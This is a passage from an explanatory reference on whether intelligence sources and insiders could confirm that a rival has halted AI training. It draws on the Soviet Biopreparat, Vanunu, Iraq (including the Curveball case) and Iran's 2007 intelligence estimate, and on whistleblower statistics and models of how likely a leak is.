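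### Why so few insiders could describe the programme

Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, but more than fourteen years passed before a senior employee reached the West and talked. Cover stories helped to keep the secret. The public and some employees were told that the institutes did civilian research, and other employees were told that they were working on defences against germ weapons. Only a small group was cleared to know that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the centre in Koltsovo, this group was about 30 of the 4,200 staff. Many others probably guessed. A rival could hide a training run in a similar way, by telling most of the staff at a data centre that the machines were serving customers.

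Seniority didn't guarantee a full view either. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know about top-level decisions, though some picked up details from military scientists in relaxed moments. Hoffman found that Soviet officials lied to one another, including to their president, Mikhail Gorbachev. A spy in a leader's office might honestly but wrongly report that the state was keeping its promise, because officials had deceived the leader too.

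The defectors were also much less useful for showing whether the programme had ended. Yeltsin ordered it to stop in 1992, but neither Pasechnik nor Alibek could say what happened after he left, and foreign inspectors never got into the main military laboratories. Zilinskas believes parts of the programme have survived.

Spies can also make a real stop harder to believe. In the late 1960s the United States used double agents to feed the Soviet Union false hints of a secret American germ weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the work of historians who call this "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. No known Soviet leadership document mentions the hints, so their effect is uncertain. But doubts persisted in Moscow even after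 Soviet experts toured America's old facilities in late 1991 and saw rusting equipment. Davis thought hardliners had told Yeltsin that the United States could restart within months, a claim Davis considered nonsense. A government that plants false stories about its AI work to mislead spies could have similar trouble convincing its rivals if it later halts training.

### Vanunu's photographs

Mordechai Vanunu was a much more junior witness. He worked until 1985 as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, where he secretly photographed an underground plant for extracting plutonium. American teams had toured Dimona in the 1960s without finding the plant. In 1986 Vanunu took about 60 photographs to The Sunday Times in London, which asked nuclear scientists to question him and examine the pictures before it published its story on 5 October. The scientists concluded from his production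 figures that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads. Israel has never confirmed that number, which was much higher than most outsiders had thought.

Vanunu was a prisoner by then. An Israeli agent had lured him from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. In 1988 a court sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage, and he spent more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has barred him from going abroad and restricted his contact with foreigners.

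The photographs let outside experts check Vanunu's account within weeks. But photographs like these, which showed one site and were about a year old, would be poor evidence that a rival has stopped training. Convincing fakes are also easier to make now. Mulligan points out that fabricators who produced believable photographs or documents in the past had help from an intelligence agency, whereas today anyone can make them with AI. A picture of a company's list of running jobs would therefore be weaker evidence than Vanunu's pictures were in 1986, unless it contained something the verifier could check against another source, such as the site's power use at a particular hour.

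### Can a verifier find such people inside an AI programme?

A foreign agency can't recruit a well-placed source in the week that a rival declares a halt, so it has to rely mostly on sources it already has. The United States has lost many such sources in China. The New York Times reported in 2017 that Chinese authorities had killed at least a dozen CIA sources and imprisoned others between late 2010 and the end of 2012. American investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had exposed the sources or China had broken into the system they used to contact the CIA. A former CIA officer, Jerry Chun Shing Lee, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to spy for China, but the public record did not establish how far he was to blame for the losses.

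The CIA has since advertised openly for new sources. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin, Korean and Persian on how to contact it safely, and in May 2025 it released two videos in Mandarin aimed at Chinese officials. A CIA official told Reuters that the agency would not be making more videos if they weren't working, but outsiders can't easily check this. The officials the videos target may know what China's leaders have decided, but they are less likely to know what is running in a company's data centre.

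Meeting Chinese AI engineers abroad has also become harder. Pasechnik was able to defect because Moscow had let him travel to France. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some staff at DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, had to hand in their passports. Such rules may be meant to protect trade secrets, but they close off one of the safest ways for an insider to talk to a foreign government.

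American companies are easier for spies to reach because their staff travel freely and many have lived in several countries. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese firms. Someone with similar access could also tell a foreign government whether a training run had stopped.

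Potential sources must also trust the agency to protect them. In November 2026 the CIA and at least two other American intelligence bodies found that hackers had broken into a system they used. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said that the system was for analysing public and other unclassified material, and that classified information was not in danger. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), a later and less detailed account drawing on Reuters, is more alarming about the CIA, describing the targets as "sensitive networks" used by the CIA and FBI.

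Constantin (2026) reports in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that by early December officials had become more confident that hackers linked to China were responsible, though the significance of the breaches was still unclear. Beijing routinely denies such accusations. None of these reports suggests that the hackers learned the names of any agents. But the stolen material could show which companies and people the analysts were studying, and an engineer in Beijing who reads that the CIA was hacked may decide not to contact the agency.

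### Does AI make spies more useful or less?

Mulligan argues that human sources will become more important as AI improves. One reason is that AI makes good technical collection cheap for everyone, so a state gains less of an advantage from it. Another is that AI can produce enormous quantities of false material. Mulligan imagines a country that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one of interest. An agency listening in might need a human agent to tell it which calls were real. A rival that wanted to fake a training halt could similarly generate fake shutdown orders. If AI also weakens encryption, people could still pass information by hand.

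SCSP agrees that human sources are valuable but considers the classic methods of running them "untenably risky" and, in some places, nearly impossible to use safely. Phones, bank cards and cameras leave a lasting record of where people go, and face recognition can link an officer using a false name to old photographs online. Mulligan accepts much of this. AI can search months of recordings and connect an officer who left a package with the agent who collected it a week later. But countless people drop paper cups in any city every day, and Mulligan doubts that any system could pick out the one that contains a memory card. A security service can investigate every cup a known spy drops, so Mulligan expects officers with no visible link to their government to matter more.

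The paper-cup argument is weaker for an AI laboratory. If only a few hundred people know about a state's most advanced training runs, the state can watch those people instead of a whole city. Mulligan also concedes that the total supply of human intelligence may fall even as each piece becomes more valuable. The higher value doesn't help a verifier that has no source in the right company.

AI may also give insiders new reasons to talk. Mulligan notes that many people who work on AI feel conflicted about it, and that some care far more about its dangers than about which country is ahead. Someone like that might well report a secret training run, but might also stay quiet for fear that exposing it would lead the other side to resume training too.

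SCSP proposes using AI to find potential informants. Its software would look for signs of frustration or ethical doubt in what people post online, then hold hundreds of conversations at once. A human officer would make the final decision to recruit. This could produce more candidates, but a rival could easily post as a disillusioned engineer, and real engineers would have good reason to suspect a police trap.

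Agencies would then have more volunteers to check, and more of them could be frauds. Mulligan warns that an agent could run an AI model privately, train it on office gossip and past reports, and have it invent plausible secrets. AI may also help catch liars. Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory, but expects it to do worse in the field. Even 98 percent accuracy would not be enough on its own. If 20 of 1,000 volunteers were honest and the system was equally accurate with honest people and liars, about 20 honest volunteers and 20 liars would pass. Sincere but mistaken people would also pass.

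Even a good agent may report a breach too late. An agent who can safely make contact only once a month would report a breach about two weeks after it began, on average, but 100,000 chips could finish the training job described earlier in less than five days. An agent who learns of the plan beforehand has a better chance of warning the verifier in time.

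## Has intelligence ever confirmed that a rival stopped?

Intelligence agencies mostly look for broken promises. In two recent cases, American agencies also had to judge whether a hostile government had given up a weapons programme. Iraq had largely done so in the 1990s, but in 2002 the agencies told their leaders that it still had banned weapons, and the United States and its allies invaded the next year. Iran stopped its organised work on nuclear weapons in 2003, and the agencies took four years to find out.

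### Iraq destroys its weapons in secret

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons work and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors from the IAEA and UNSCOM, a new UN commission, went in to check. They and several defectors soon revealed how much foreign agencies had missed. In November 1990 American analysts had thought that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had seen no organised programme. Iraq had been much closer than that. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* on Iraq, by a panel that President George W. Bush appointed after the 2003 invasion, found that this "humbling discovery" strongly influenced later American assessments.

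Iraq at first meant to keep some of what it had not declared. But according to an internal CIA review, which Time quoted after its release in 2012, the inspections were more intrusive than Iraq's leaders had expected. The leaders apparently panicked, secretly destroyed much of what they had hidden and got rid of the evidence. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found that Saddam Hussein had ordered his son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, to destroy the biological weapons in 1991. Iraq's work to enrich uranium for a bomb essentially ended that year too. But Iraq kept a germ factory at Al-Hakam and lied about its past. Because it had destroyed the evidence, it could not prove that the weapons were gone.

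UNSCOM came fairly close to the truth on its own. *['Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities]*

A UN summary of the inspectors' June 1995 report records that they understood most of Iraq's past missile and chemical programmes, and that the remaining uncertainties did not suggest an effort to hide a continuing one. But they had no credible account of the biological work. Earlier that year they had confronted Iraq about importing far more bacterial growth medium than its civilian laboratories could have used.

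### What Hussein Kamel told the inspectors

Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan on 8 August 1995. Two weeks later he spent about three hours with Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, and two other officials. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File*, he said that Iraq had destroyed all its biological, chemical, nuclear and missile weapons, and that he had ordered the destruction of the chemical ones himself. When an inspector objected that his team could find no traces of the destroyed germ weapons, Kamel first said that Iraq had destroyed them after the inspectors' visits, then before the inspectors arrived, and then in the month they came.

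Kamel did not say that Iraq had lost interest in such weapons. It still had missile blueprints, nuclear designs on microfiche, and disks of nuclear information. Weapons staff had taken documents home, and an elite guard unit was hiding two Russian missile launchers. The inspector asked why Iraq would keep launchers without missiles, and Kamel replied that this was "the first step to return to production".

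Kamel had excellent access, and he had no obvious reason to play down the weapons of a government he now openly opposed. But he had overseen the programmes he was describing, and the inspectors could not rule out that he was protecting some part of them.

His defection frightened Iraq into telling more of the truth. It handed over a large cache of documents and admitted that its earlier declarations had been deliberately misleading. It also admitted that before the Gulf War it had produced 30,165 litres of germ agents and armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with them. The CIA review concluded years later that this was a real change of policy. According to the National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), the review found that Iraq's statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate. At the time, however, the main lesson analysts in Washington and London drew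 was that Iraq had hidden a large germ weapons programme from inspectors for four years.

Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and gunmen killed him within days. Democracy Now! reported that Bush and his secretary of state, Colin Powell, both later cited him while making the case for war, although a transcript that Newsweek obtained showed Kamel had said the weapons were gone. Even quoted in full, his 1995 statement could not have shown what Iraq was doing in 2002.

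### Curveball's mobile laboratories

UN inspectors left Iraq in late 1998, and American agencies had few other sources there. The agencies acknowledged that they had no reliable evidence that Iraq had resumed producing germ weapons, but they thought it would probably expand its work without inspections. Early in 2000, they began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. He was the defector who made up the story about mobile laboratories.

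Over about the next 20 months, the Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports. He claimed that Iraq had several mobile units for producing germ agents, that one had started production as early as 1997, and that he had been present at an accident that killed several colleagues. German intelligence questioned him and passed on the results, but would not give the Americans direct access to him. The Pentagon's service considered itself a "conduit" and did not try to check whether he was honest.

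The WMD Commission found plenty of warnings about Curveball. The Germans had said that he spoke no English, but an American official who met him in May 2000 found that he spoke it very well and seemed to have a hangover. In 2002 another foreign service told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile units used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to mislead anyone studying the images.

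That autumn, a German intelligence officer told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball had had a nervous breakdown and might be making things up. CIA officials argued about him at a heated meeting on 19 December. One pointed out that nobody had properly vetted him, and that he had become less helpful after he obtained the right to stay in Germany. A weapons analyst, whose view prevailed, replied that Curveball's reports were detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported them.

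The supporting evidence was thin. Three other sources had each provided one report about mobile facilities. One of them later retracted his story. The Pentagon's service had already declared another a fabricator but failed to withdraw his report, so analysts used it again.

In October 2002 the agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint American assessment, which said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. Earlier estimates had said that it could have them. The CIA did not withdraw Curveball's reports until May 2004. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) pointed to a passage near the end of the commission's Iraq chapter about two CIA analysts who lost their positions after questioning his reliability.

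### How analysts explained away a real stop

The Iraq Survey Group found no germ weapon stockpiles, no mobile germ factories and no evidence that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. Two trailers that American officials had taken for mobile germ factories were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers had known about some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy weapons. The commission thought that even if an agency had recruited one of them, "doubts would have lingered".

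The commission thought it was reasonable for analysts to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and repeatedly deceived inspectors, but blamed them for letting that suspicion harden into a presumption. They came to require evidence that Iraq did not have the weapons and often treated contrary evidence as a sign of Iraqi deception.

For example, Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes that most of the agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The CIA argued in a memorandum that years of fruitless UN searches for the mobile laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". The commission found no sign that the analysts had considered the possibility that there was nothing to find.

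Part of the explanation, according to another CIA review known as the Kerr report, is that technical analysis of Iraq had remained largely separate from analysis of its politics and culture. Weapons specialists therefore had little help in working out why a government without banned weapons might behave as if it had some. One reason, according to the Iraq Survey Group, was that Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq had such weapons.

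British inquiries found similar faults. In 2004 the Butler review reported that Britain's intelligence assessors tended to overreact to earlier mistakes, which encouraged worst-case estimates. In 2016 the Chilcot inquiry found that neither the assessors nor policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons or programmes.

### Iran's hidden plant and its hidden stop

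In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched further, a bomb. The following March, an American research institute published satellite images of the construction there, which included two large underground halls for enrichment machines. The IAEA then found that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. In October 2003 Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment and accept closer inspection.

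At about the same time, Iran also stopped a secret military project to design a nuclear weapon. It could not announce this because it had never admitted that the project existed. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, describes how long American agencies took to notice. In 2005 they judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In June 2007 they had nearly finished a new estimate with much the same conclusion, but they started again because of new information.

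The agencies did not publish their evidence, and most of what outsiders know comes from officials who spoke anonymously to reporters. American intelligence already had a laptop containing documents about Iranian warhead work. According to a Washington Post article reposted by Middle East Transparent, the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency directed vast resources towards spying on people who might have been involved. The agencies intercepted conversations, including some by a military officer whose name was on the laptop.

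CBS News' *Yet More NIE Stuff* quoted a New York Times report that the agencies had also obtained notes of discussions among Iranian military officials, some of whom complained bitterly about their superiors' decision to shut down the work in late 2003. The Irish Times' *Iran report guided by fear of past US mistakes* described what may have been the same material as a journal by someone who helped to manage the programme. It also mentioned intercepts of an official who was still complaining about the decision in 2007. FPRI's *Policy Disruption by NIE* (2008) noted reports that a defector might have contributed too. The Fiscal Times' *Intel Shows Iran Nuclear Threat not Imminent* (2012) reported that the United States had intercepted the communications of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist widely believed to have led the weapons work.

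### Testing for a trick

The agencies worried that Iran had planted the new evidence. According to a New York Times article, they formed a "red team", a group whose job is to argue the opposing case, to examine whether the material was disinformation. Treverton adds that analysts reviewed their old assessments as well as the new information. Since the Iraq failure, the agencies that collected intelligence had to formally review the reliability of their own sources. The finished estimate had 140 pages, 1,500 source notes and an annex on other possible explanations. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, spent several afternoons challenging the two officials responsible to prove their conclusion.

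The content of the evidence also made a trick less likely. To plant these complaints, Iran would have had to supply proof that it had run a secret weapons programme and lied to the IAEA about it. A government trying to escape suspicion would probably choose a less damaging story. The new evidence did make the agencies more confident that the programme had existed.

### What exactly had stopped?

The estimate's key judgements, which Bush released in December 2007, showed that the agencies were much surer about the past than about the present.

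| Judgement about Iran | Confidence |
|---|---|
| It halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003 | High |
| The halt lasted at least several years | High |
| The activities that stopped made up the entire weapons programme | Only moderate, in the view of the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council, which oversaw the estimate |
| It had not restarted the programme by mid-2007 | Moderate |
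| It was at least keeping open the option of developing nuclear weapons | Moderate to high |
| It would maintain the halt indefinitely | Not enough intelligence to judge confidently |

A footnote defined the "nuclear weapons program" as work on designing and building a weapon, and any secret work on converting or enriching uranium. It excluded Iran's declared enrichment, which had resumed in January 2006. James Schlesinger, a former CIA director, objected that this left out the activity that worried other governments most. He called the production of bomb material the "long pole in the tent" of a nuclear arms programme, as The Washington Times (2015) recalled. Treverton agrees that how soon Iran could have a bomb depended on the supply of this material rather than on weapon design. The agencies still expected that Iran could probably produce enough for a bomb sometime between 2010 and 2015,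 so the halt had not changed their timetable.

Other critics questioned whether the finding would stay true. If the agencies had needed four years to notice that the work had stopped, they might also need years to notice a restart, and the National Intelligence Council was not sure that it would detect one quickly. *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate* (Phillips, 2008) criticized Bush for releasing only a summary and withholding the evidence. The finding's accuracy mattered because, as *Behind Iran's nuclear weapons "halt"* (Goodman and Bowen, 2008) pointed out, it had removed any grounds for military action for the foreseeable future. Bush wondered whether analysts had tried so hard to avoid repeating the Iraq mistake that they had underestimated Iran.

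### What later evidence showed

The main finding has held up well. GBH's *A Peek Inside the CIA as It Tries to Assess Iran* (2012) reported that the agencies still stood by it more than four years later. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the estimate, wrote in *2007 Iran Nuclear NIE* that the agencies had re-examined the evidence several times over twelve years and confirmed their key findings each time.

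However, the halt was less complete than the headline suggested. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *U.S. Intelligence Estimates and the Iranian Nuclear Program*, a 2010 estimate found that Iran had done some basic weapons-related research since 2003 but had not restarted the programme. In 2015, the IAEA similarly concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and carried out some relevant activities afterwards, but it found no credible signs of such activities after 2009.

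In 2010 the agencies also intercepted Iranian officials discussing the nuclear programme in a way that suggested a restart, but judged the evidence unpersuasive. The Washington Examiner's *A Faulty Intelligence Report Lives On* presented the episode as a blow to the 2007 finding. Its concern was reasonable, since analysts had also dismissed inconvenient evidence about Iraq, but the IAEA's later conclusions supported the agencies.

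### Why an honest stop is hard to believe

An agency searching Iraq for mobile germ laboratories would find nothing if there were none, and might also find nothing if Iraq had hidden them well. When analysts cannot tell which explanation is right, they tend to rely on what they already know about the rival. Iraq had lied before, so they assumed it was lying again. A proven liar does deserve less trust, but by then almost nothing Iraq did could have changed the analysts' minds. A verifier can avoid this by writing down, before it looks, what it would expect to find if the rival had stopped.

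In Iran, analysts had evidence of the stop itself. Someone had ordered it, and the people who lost their work were angry. Their complaints were not meant to reassure Washington, which made them more believable than an official denial. Kamel had also described an order from the inside, but he was a single witness, and the destruction had left little that inspectors could check. The deceptions revealed after his defection then overshadowed his statement that the weapons were gone.

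### How far the comparison with AI goes

A verifier checking an AI halt could face the same problem. If it finds no secret training run, the rival may have stopped or may have hidden the run well. OpenAI's three-week delay in announcing that it had resumed training broke no promise, but it could make outsiders slower to believe the company's next pause. A state that has halted training might also stay vague because it doesn't want a hostile neighbour to know how far it has fallen behind, much as Saddam wanted to keep Iran uncertain.

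The argument over Iran's declared enrichment also has a close parallel in AI. A company that halts training but keeps 100,000 chips running for customers still has the part of its training operation that would take longest to replace. A verifier could therefore correctly confirm that training has stopped without showing that the company would need long to restart it.

An AI halt may be easier to confirm in some ways than Iraq's disarmament was, since it would probably leave more witnesses and records. Few Iraqis knew about Saddam's decisions, and Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have supported its account.

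The comparison fails mainly because an AI training run can take far less time than making a nuclear weapon. In 1997 American analysts thought that Iraq would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon once it restarted its programme. Iran also still needed years of enrichment in 2007. A four-year delay in understanding either programme was serious, but neither country would necessarily have built a bomb in that time. In four years, the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier could finish its training job more than 300 times.

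Software is also much easier to keep than a weapon. Iraq's hidden blueprints and launchers would have helped it rebuild its missiles, but it would still have had to manufacture them. A company that stops using a model can keep it and switch it back on later. Deleting the model would be more reassuring, but nobody can easily prove that no copy remains.

A rival that wants others to believe it has stopped should therefore avoid Iraq's mistake of acting first and trying to prove it afterwards. It could invite outsiders to watch the shutdown, preserve the job records from before and after it, and tell the verifier in advance which systems will keep running.

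## Would an insider speak, and how soon?

A company that broke a training halt would probably leave more witnesses than Iraq's secret disarmament did, but they would help a verifier only if they spoke up. If 300 employees know that their company is still training models after promising to stop, one of them may report it. The verifier would want to know how likely that is, and whether the report would come within days or after years.

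### What thirty whistleblowers did

There are too few broken AI agreements to study, so the best evidence comes from other industries. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers, and the other on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, from intelligence to energy.

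At least 90 percent of the 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed, and about four in five of these insiders were executives or mid-level employees. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers seemed to act partly for moral reasons. Many had other motives too, including grudges (at least 33 percent) and money (27 percent). Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation for speaking up, usually harassment or dismissal, and at least four received death threats. Some figures are minimums or ranges because the public record left some cases unclear.

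At least 67 percent of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fairly quick for a decade-long fraud, but far too slow for a training run that 100,000 chips can finish in under a week. Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside their organisation, though at least 83 percent made their last report to an outsider. An engineer who learns of a secret training run might therefore spend months raising it with managers before any verifier hears about it.

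The wrongdoing itself lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases where it was continuous and had a known end date. The average was about seven years, partly because two cases ran for 26 and 38 years. These figures include both the time before the whistleblower found out and the time between the report and the end of the wrongdoing, so they don't measure how long the wrongdoing took to detect.

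A more serious problem, which Beri and Baker acknowledge, is that the lists contain only people who spoke up and eventually got results. They leave out employees who knew and said nothing, and most of those whose reports went nowhere. The 87 percent figure shows that people who speak up usually have moral reasons, but most people with moral objections may still stay silent. The lists also favour famous cases, which probably explains why only 13 percent of the whistleblowers sought anonymity. And 73 percent of the cases happened in the United States, so they are weak evidence of what an engineer in Beijing would do.

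Some of the patterns also appear in studies that aren't biased towards famous cases. Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers whose top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law entitled them to a share of any money recovered. Another study also found that whistleblowers tended to report internally first and externally later.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) is a larger study that started from frauds instead of whistleblowers. It examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator (7 percent). Employees were among the best single sources, but somebody else exposed most of the frauds. This study also covers only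 frauds that came out. The same economists later estimated that about two-thirds of frauds at large American companies normally stay hidden.

### Reports from inside AI companies

There are only a few public cases from AI companies, and none involves a broken halt. The closest is probably that of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then looked further and confirmed it. By then at least 17 months had passed since the test.

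Baker and colleagues cite another report from 2024, which said that a leading AI company had suppressed whistleblowers. The company was OpenAI, whose employees had complained to the SEC that their contracts discouraged them from going to regulators.

News that doesn't involve a broken promise can come out much faster, as with the June 2026 leak about the return of Anthropic's withdrawn models. But an employee who reports a secret training run would risk much more than the source of that leak did.

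AI researchers may have more to lose than most whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who claimed that Meta had offered several of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. They also describe the industry as tight-knit, so researchers who report an employer may lose friends as well as their job. Social pressure discouraged at least 47 percent of the whistleblowers in their sample, and fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43 percent. At least 40 percent doubted that anyone would act on their report.

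### How many people would know?

Developers often list the contributors to a new model, which gives a rough idea of how many people the work involves. Baker and colleagues counted the names for three models or model families, and Scher and colleagues later did the same for six.

| Model | Developer | People listed | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 287 | Baker and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 | Scher and colleagues |
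| Llama 3 | Meta | 529 or 559 | Both |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 1,254 | Baker and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google DeepMind | 1,135 | Scher and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 | Scher and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 | Scher and colleagues |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 | Scher and colleagues |

The Chinese lists are much shorter than the American ones. A Chinese developer may therefore have fewer potential whistleblowers, although companies differ in whom they name.

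The six lists that Scher and colleagues counted add up to 2,708 people. Other companies, such as Anthropic and xAI, don't publish enough detail to count, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies, including these, employ about 5,000 researchers. A verifier could conceivably keep in touch with a large share of these researchers.

The number of people who would know about a particular breach is harder to estimate. A contributor who only prepared data or tested the finished model might never hear about a later secret run. On the other hand, the lists usually omit people who build and maintain data centres. OpenAI's list for GPT-4 seems to leave out the Microsoft staff who designed the computing infrastructure.

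A rival could also choose a much smaller team. OpenAI counted only 85 people as core contributors to GPT-4. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computing to develop a leading model. If he is right, a rival would want people from this very small group for a secret project, and a verifier might notice if several of them stopped publishing or changed jobs at once.

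### The chance that someone talks

A simple formula links the number of people who know to the chance of a report. Suppose that N people know about a breach, and that each has the same small chance, r, of reporting it in any given year, whatever the others do. Together they produce N·r reports a year on average. The chance that at least one report has reached the verifier by time t, measured in years, is then:

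1 − exp(−N·r·t)

Here exp is the exponential function, and exp(−N·r·t) is the chance that everyone has stayed silent.

With 300 people and a reporting rate of 0.1 percent a year, the verifier can expect about one report every three years and four months. At 1 percent, it can expect three a year.

| People who know | Yearly rate per person | Chance of a report in 4.5 days | In three months | In a year |
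|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3.6% | 53% | 95% |
| 300 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 7% | 26% |
| 30 | 1% | 0.4% | 7% | 26% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.7% | 3% |

The 4.5 days is how long 100,000 chips would take to finish the training job described at the start of this reference. Even in the most favourable row, the rival would finish that job before anyone reported it about 96% of the time. Because people remember what they did, a report could still come later and might lead to a penalty, but it would be too late to stop the training. Insiders are much more likely to expose a breach in time if it goes on for months, as a rival's effort to build a series of better models would.

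The result depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured for AI companies. The 30 case studies can't be used to estimate it, because they don't count the people who knew and stayed silent.

### Grimes and the very low rate

The best-known attempt to estimate such a rate is much more pessimistic about insiders. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a fake moon landing or a hidden cure for cancer would have come out long ago. He used three real secrets to estimate how often people leak:

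- the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden exposed after about six years
- the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin became available
- misleading forensic work at the FBI, which the scientist Frederic Whitehurst exposed after about six years

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He then divided the risk among everyone who might have known, which he put at 30,000 people for PRISM, 6,700 for Tuskegee and 500 for the FBI. The yearly rate per person was about 0.0004 percent for PRISM and Tuskegee and 0.0245 percent for the FBI.

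He used the lowest rate in his main calculations to favor the supposed conspirators. At that rate, 300 people who knew about a secret training run would have about a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it within a year. At the FBI rate, the chance would be about 7 percent.

These rates are probably too low for this purpose. Grimes deliberately counted the National Security Agency's whole staff to make his estimate as low as possible, and he acknowledged that far fewer people had probably known about PRISM. If only 300 had known, the same calculation would give 0.04 percent, a hundred times his estimate. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes this criticism at length, and adds that Grimes studied only secrets that came out. Including secrets that lasted would lower the rate, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

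Hagen also reports an objection by the philosopher M Dentith that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. Whitehurst, for example, exposed fraud he had taken no part in. Hagen replies that all three worked within the institutions concerned. This is mildly encouraging for a verifier, because someone outside the secret team might discover its work and report it. However, Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and the scandal became public only in 1998. A verifier should count only reports that reach it, so these internal complaints would not have raised r.

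The mathematics also has a problem. Grimes calculated the chance of at least one leak in a year, then used it as the average number of leaks per year. A chance can't be more than 1, so his formula never allows more than one expected leak a year, however many people know. This hardly matters when leaks are rare. But for 300 people who each have a 1 percent chance of leaking in a year, his formula gives a 61 percent chance of exposure within a year, compared with 95 percent in the table.

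His original formula also went wrong when the number of people changed. In one example, the people who knew a secret gradually died, and the chance that it had come out rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, attacked the paper soon after it appeared. One contributor to PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) pointed out that statisticians had published models for changing risks in 1972. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk over time, so the chance no longer falls, but it keeps the limit of one leak a year.

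The Soviet germ weapons programme gives another rough estimate. About 30 of the 4,200 staff at the Vector centre had clearance to know its real purpose. If the same share applied to 30,000 employees across the programme, about 200 people knew. It took about fourteen and a half years for one of them to reach the West and talk, which is a rate of about 0.03 percent per person per year. A single defection is very weak evidence, and the staff total is only illustrative. But the result is close to Grimes's FBI figure and well below the table's lower rate of 0.1 percent, which may be too high for a closed, frightened organisation.

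### Why insiders don't act independently

The formula treats each employee's decision to speak as independent of the others'. But employees share managers, friends, rumours and fears, so if one stays silent, the others are more likely to stay silent too.

Suppose a verifier can't tell whether a company is open or closed. In an open company, each of 300 people has a 1 percent yearly chance of reporting a breach. In a closed one, everyone is too loyal or too scared to talk. If the two are equally likely, the verifier might put the average rate, 0.5 percent, into the formula and get a 78 percent chance of a report within a year. The true chance is about 48 percent, because half the time no report will ever come. Adding employees would barely help, since even with 3,000 the chance could not rise above 50 percent.

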